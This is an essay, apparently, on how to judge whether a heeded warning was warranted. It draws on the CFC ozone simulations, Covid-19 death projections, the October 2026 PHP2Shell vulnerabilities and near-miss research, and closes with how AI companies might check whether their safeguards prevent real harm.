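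Nobody can observe what would have happened to the ozone layer if CFCs had not been regulated, so Paul Newman of NASA and colleagues simulated it in 2009. They assumed that CFC production would have grown by 3% a year. In their model, two-thirds of the world's ozone was gone by 2065, and the radiation that causes sunburn had more than doubled in summer at northern middle latitudes.

Scientists had separately tested the chemistry behind this result. In 1987, research aircraft flew into the ozone hole and found that ozone was scarce where a reactive form of chlorine was abundant. Chlorine levels in the upper atmosphere later fell as countries phased out CFCs, and the ozone layer began to recover.

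The assumption about human behaviour is much weaker. The United States had already banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, and governments would hardly have let production grow for decades while the ozone layer disappeared. The simulation is therefore good evidence that the danger was real, but it probably overstates how much harm this treaty prevented.

### Covid-19 projections

On March 16, 2020, Neil Ferguson and colleagues at Imperial College London projected about 510,000 deaths from Covid-19 in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States. For these figures, they assumed that neither governments nor individuals did anything in response, a scenario they called unlikely. Critics later treated the projections as forecasts that had failed.

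The actual death toll can't refute a projection whose condition was never met, but the projection's assumptions can be checked against later evidence. The British figure assumed that 81% of people would catch the virus and that about 0.9% of them would die. Later studies of rich countries mostly put the death rate among infected people before vaccines at between 0.5% and a little over 1%, so hundreds of thousands of deaths was a reasonable projection. The Italian province of Bergamo offers a partial comparison, because the virus spread widely there before the authorities reacted. More than six times as many people as usual died there in March 2020.

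Other projections have no such defence. In April 2020, researchers at Uppsala University and elsewhere used a similar model to estimate that Sweden's existing policy, which was much less strict than Britain's, would lead to about 96,000 deaths. Sweden broadly kept that policy, and about 10,000 people had died by the end of the year. Swedes may have avoided each other more than the model assumed, but the researchers' task included predicting how people would behave under the policy.

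Even if the danger was real, it may be unclear which response prevented the harm. Simon Wood, a statistician at the University of Edinburgh, worked backwards from daily deaths and concluded that infections in Britain were probably falling before the first full lockdown began in late March. A week before the lockdown, the government had asked people to avoid unnecessary contact. If Wood is right, that request and people's own caution had already started to bring infections down, and the lockdown gets too much credit.

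### The PHP flaws of October 2026

About 70% of websites use the programming language PHP. In August 2026, the security firm Calif and OpenAI separately reported a flaw that could let a stranger take over a server. The PHP Foundation, which funds the language's development, admits in *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) that one of its developers had seen the first signs in 2024. Nobody knew then how to exploit the flaw, and the security team went months without agreeing on a fix. In 2026, AI-assisted audits produced a working attack on a common type of server with default settings, so the team had confirmed how the attack worked before it warned the public.

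The largest web hosts got the fixes privately, but word leaked a day before the public release on October 21. Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline, according to Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*. Japanese banks also went offline, as Constantin (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*. (PHP2Shell is the nickname for the main flaw and a related one.)

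The expected wave of attacks did not come. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* found no known break-ins at real organisations as of October 26. Attackers had taken over a researcher's decoy server 35 times, but the researcher had deliberately left it unpatched and made it easy to attack. The takeovers proved that the attack could work outside a laboratory, but not that it would work on an ordinary website.

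Patching and the difficulty of the attack are both possible reasons for the calm. Luitjes (2026), in *I want my Wednesday back*, explains that the best public method worked only if four requests in a row reached the same one of a server's many PHP processes, and the attacker knew the exact version of the software. Luitjes estimates that an attack on a moderately busy site would take about 50,000 attempts over several days, and mocks the security companies that told everyone to patch within 15 minutes.

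To judge whether a heeded warning was necessary, one needs to know what happened to systems without the fix. GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) reports about 209,000 attempts to exploit the PHP flaws on the company's sensors by October 28, but only two successes against the vulnerable sensors, both from a single address. ELLIO's *wp2shell in the wild under 48 hours from patch to mass exploitation* (2026) reports that in July attackers began a mass campaign against a flaw in WordPress, the website software, within two days of the fix. That recent example made an urgent warning about PHP reasonable, even though the PHP flaws turned out to be harder to exploit.

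The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) later described an attack by hackers with suspected links to China, who apparently used AI tools to help write their software. They targeted 240 firewalls and took full control of 25, including three in an environment affiliated with the US government. Researchers had observed this attack on October 25, the day before the reassuring reports, so the early calm was partly due to a delay in reporting.

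The firewalls came from Palo Alto Networks (Arghire, 2026, *Palo Alto Networks Patches Fragnesia Flaw Used to Root Firewalls*). They had no fix on October 22 (Zorz, 2026, *What the PHP2Shell vulnerability means for Fortinet, Cisco and Palo Alto customers*), and only some versions had one by October 26 (Security NEXT, 2026, *「PHP2Shell」「HTTP2Shell」のいずれも影響*). They were by accident an unprotected group, and the hackers broke into about a tenth of those they targeted. But the firewalls were also easier to attack than most websites, partly because they let PHP use so much memory, and the hackers combined the PHP flaws with another one.

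Ordinary websites fared better even without the fix. In *PHP2Shell Attacks Root Palo Alto Firewalls but Fail Against WordPress* (2026), Arghire reports that more than 22.6 million exposed systems were potentially affected, but that no WordPress site had been compromised by October 30. If many of those sites were still unpatched, patching can't be the main reason they weren't compromised, though it may have helped by protecting the biggest targets. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over*, credits both the private distribution of fixes and luck.

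In December, Irei (2026) still asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether this had been an emergency or an overreaction. It was an emergency for the owners of those firewalls. For most websites, the warning was right about the flaws but wrong about how quickly attackers would be able to use them.

*PHP2Shell in the Wild* (2026), by the security company CrowdSec, made its assessment easy to check by listing signs that mass attacks were beginning, such as a public attack method that worked on default settings or a rise above the recent rate of 130 new attack sources a day.

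### When people learn from a near miss

Luck can hide a danger, just as prevention can. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley of Georgetown University study near misses, which they define as events that could well have ended in disaster but by chance did not. In experiments published in 2008, participants judged a manager whose space mission had escaped failure by luck almost as favourably as one whose mission had simply succeeded. People who knew about earlier near misses also made riskier choices.

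The loss of the space shuttle Columbia shows how dangerous this can be. Foam had broken off the fuel tank on many earlier flights without causing a disaster, and NASA's managers came to treat it as a maintenance problem. In 2003, a piece of foam damaged Columbia's wing at launch, and all seven astronauts died when the shuttle broke up on its return.

Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin found in 2012 that people's reaction depends on what they notice. If participants heard only that earlier hurricanes had left their home undamaged, they became less willing to take precautions. If they also heard about a visible sign of danger, such as a tree that had fallen on a neighbour's car, they saw the earlier storms as disasters that almost happened and no longer took them as proof of safety.

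People who issue warnings can use this finding by publishing evidence of what nearly went wrong. For anyone who patched a website in October and thinks it was a waste of time, the 25 firewalls are the equivalent of the neighbour's car. Mackie's *False Alarms and Near Misses*, a briefing note for a warning research centre at University College London, recommends explaining such events to the public. It compares a good warning to fire insurance, which isn't a mistake just because the house never burns down. The comparison doesn't justify every warning, because insurance can be overpriced.

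AI companies can gather this kind of evidence without waiting for a disaster. They can test a copy of a model without its safeguards in a sealed environment, as researchers did on a small scale when they gave novices unfiltered models in a biology laboratory. They can also ask outside experts whether the requests their filters blocked would have led to serious harm. If the unprotected model gives little help and nearly all the blocked requests are innocent, the company should count its warning as a false alarm and relax the safeguards. If attackers keep trying and the unprotected model would have helped them, an uneventful year is a reason to keep the safeguards.
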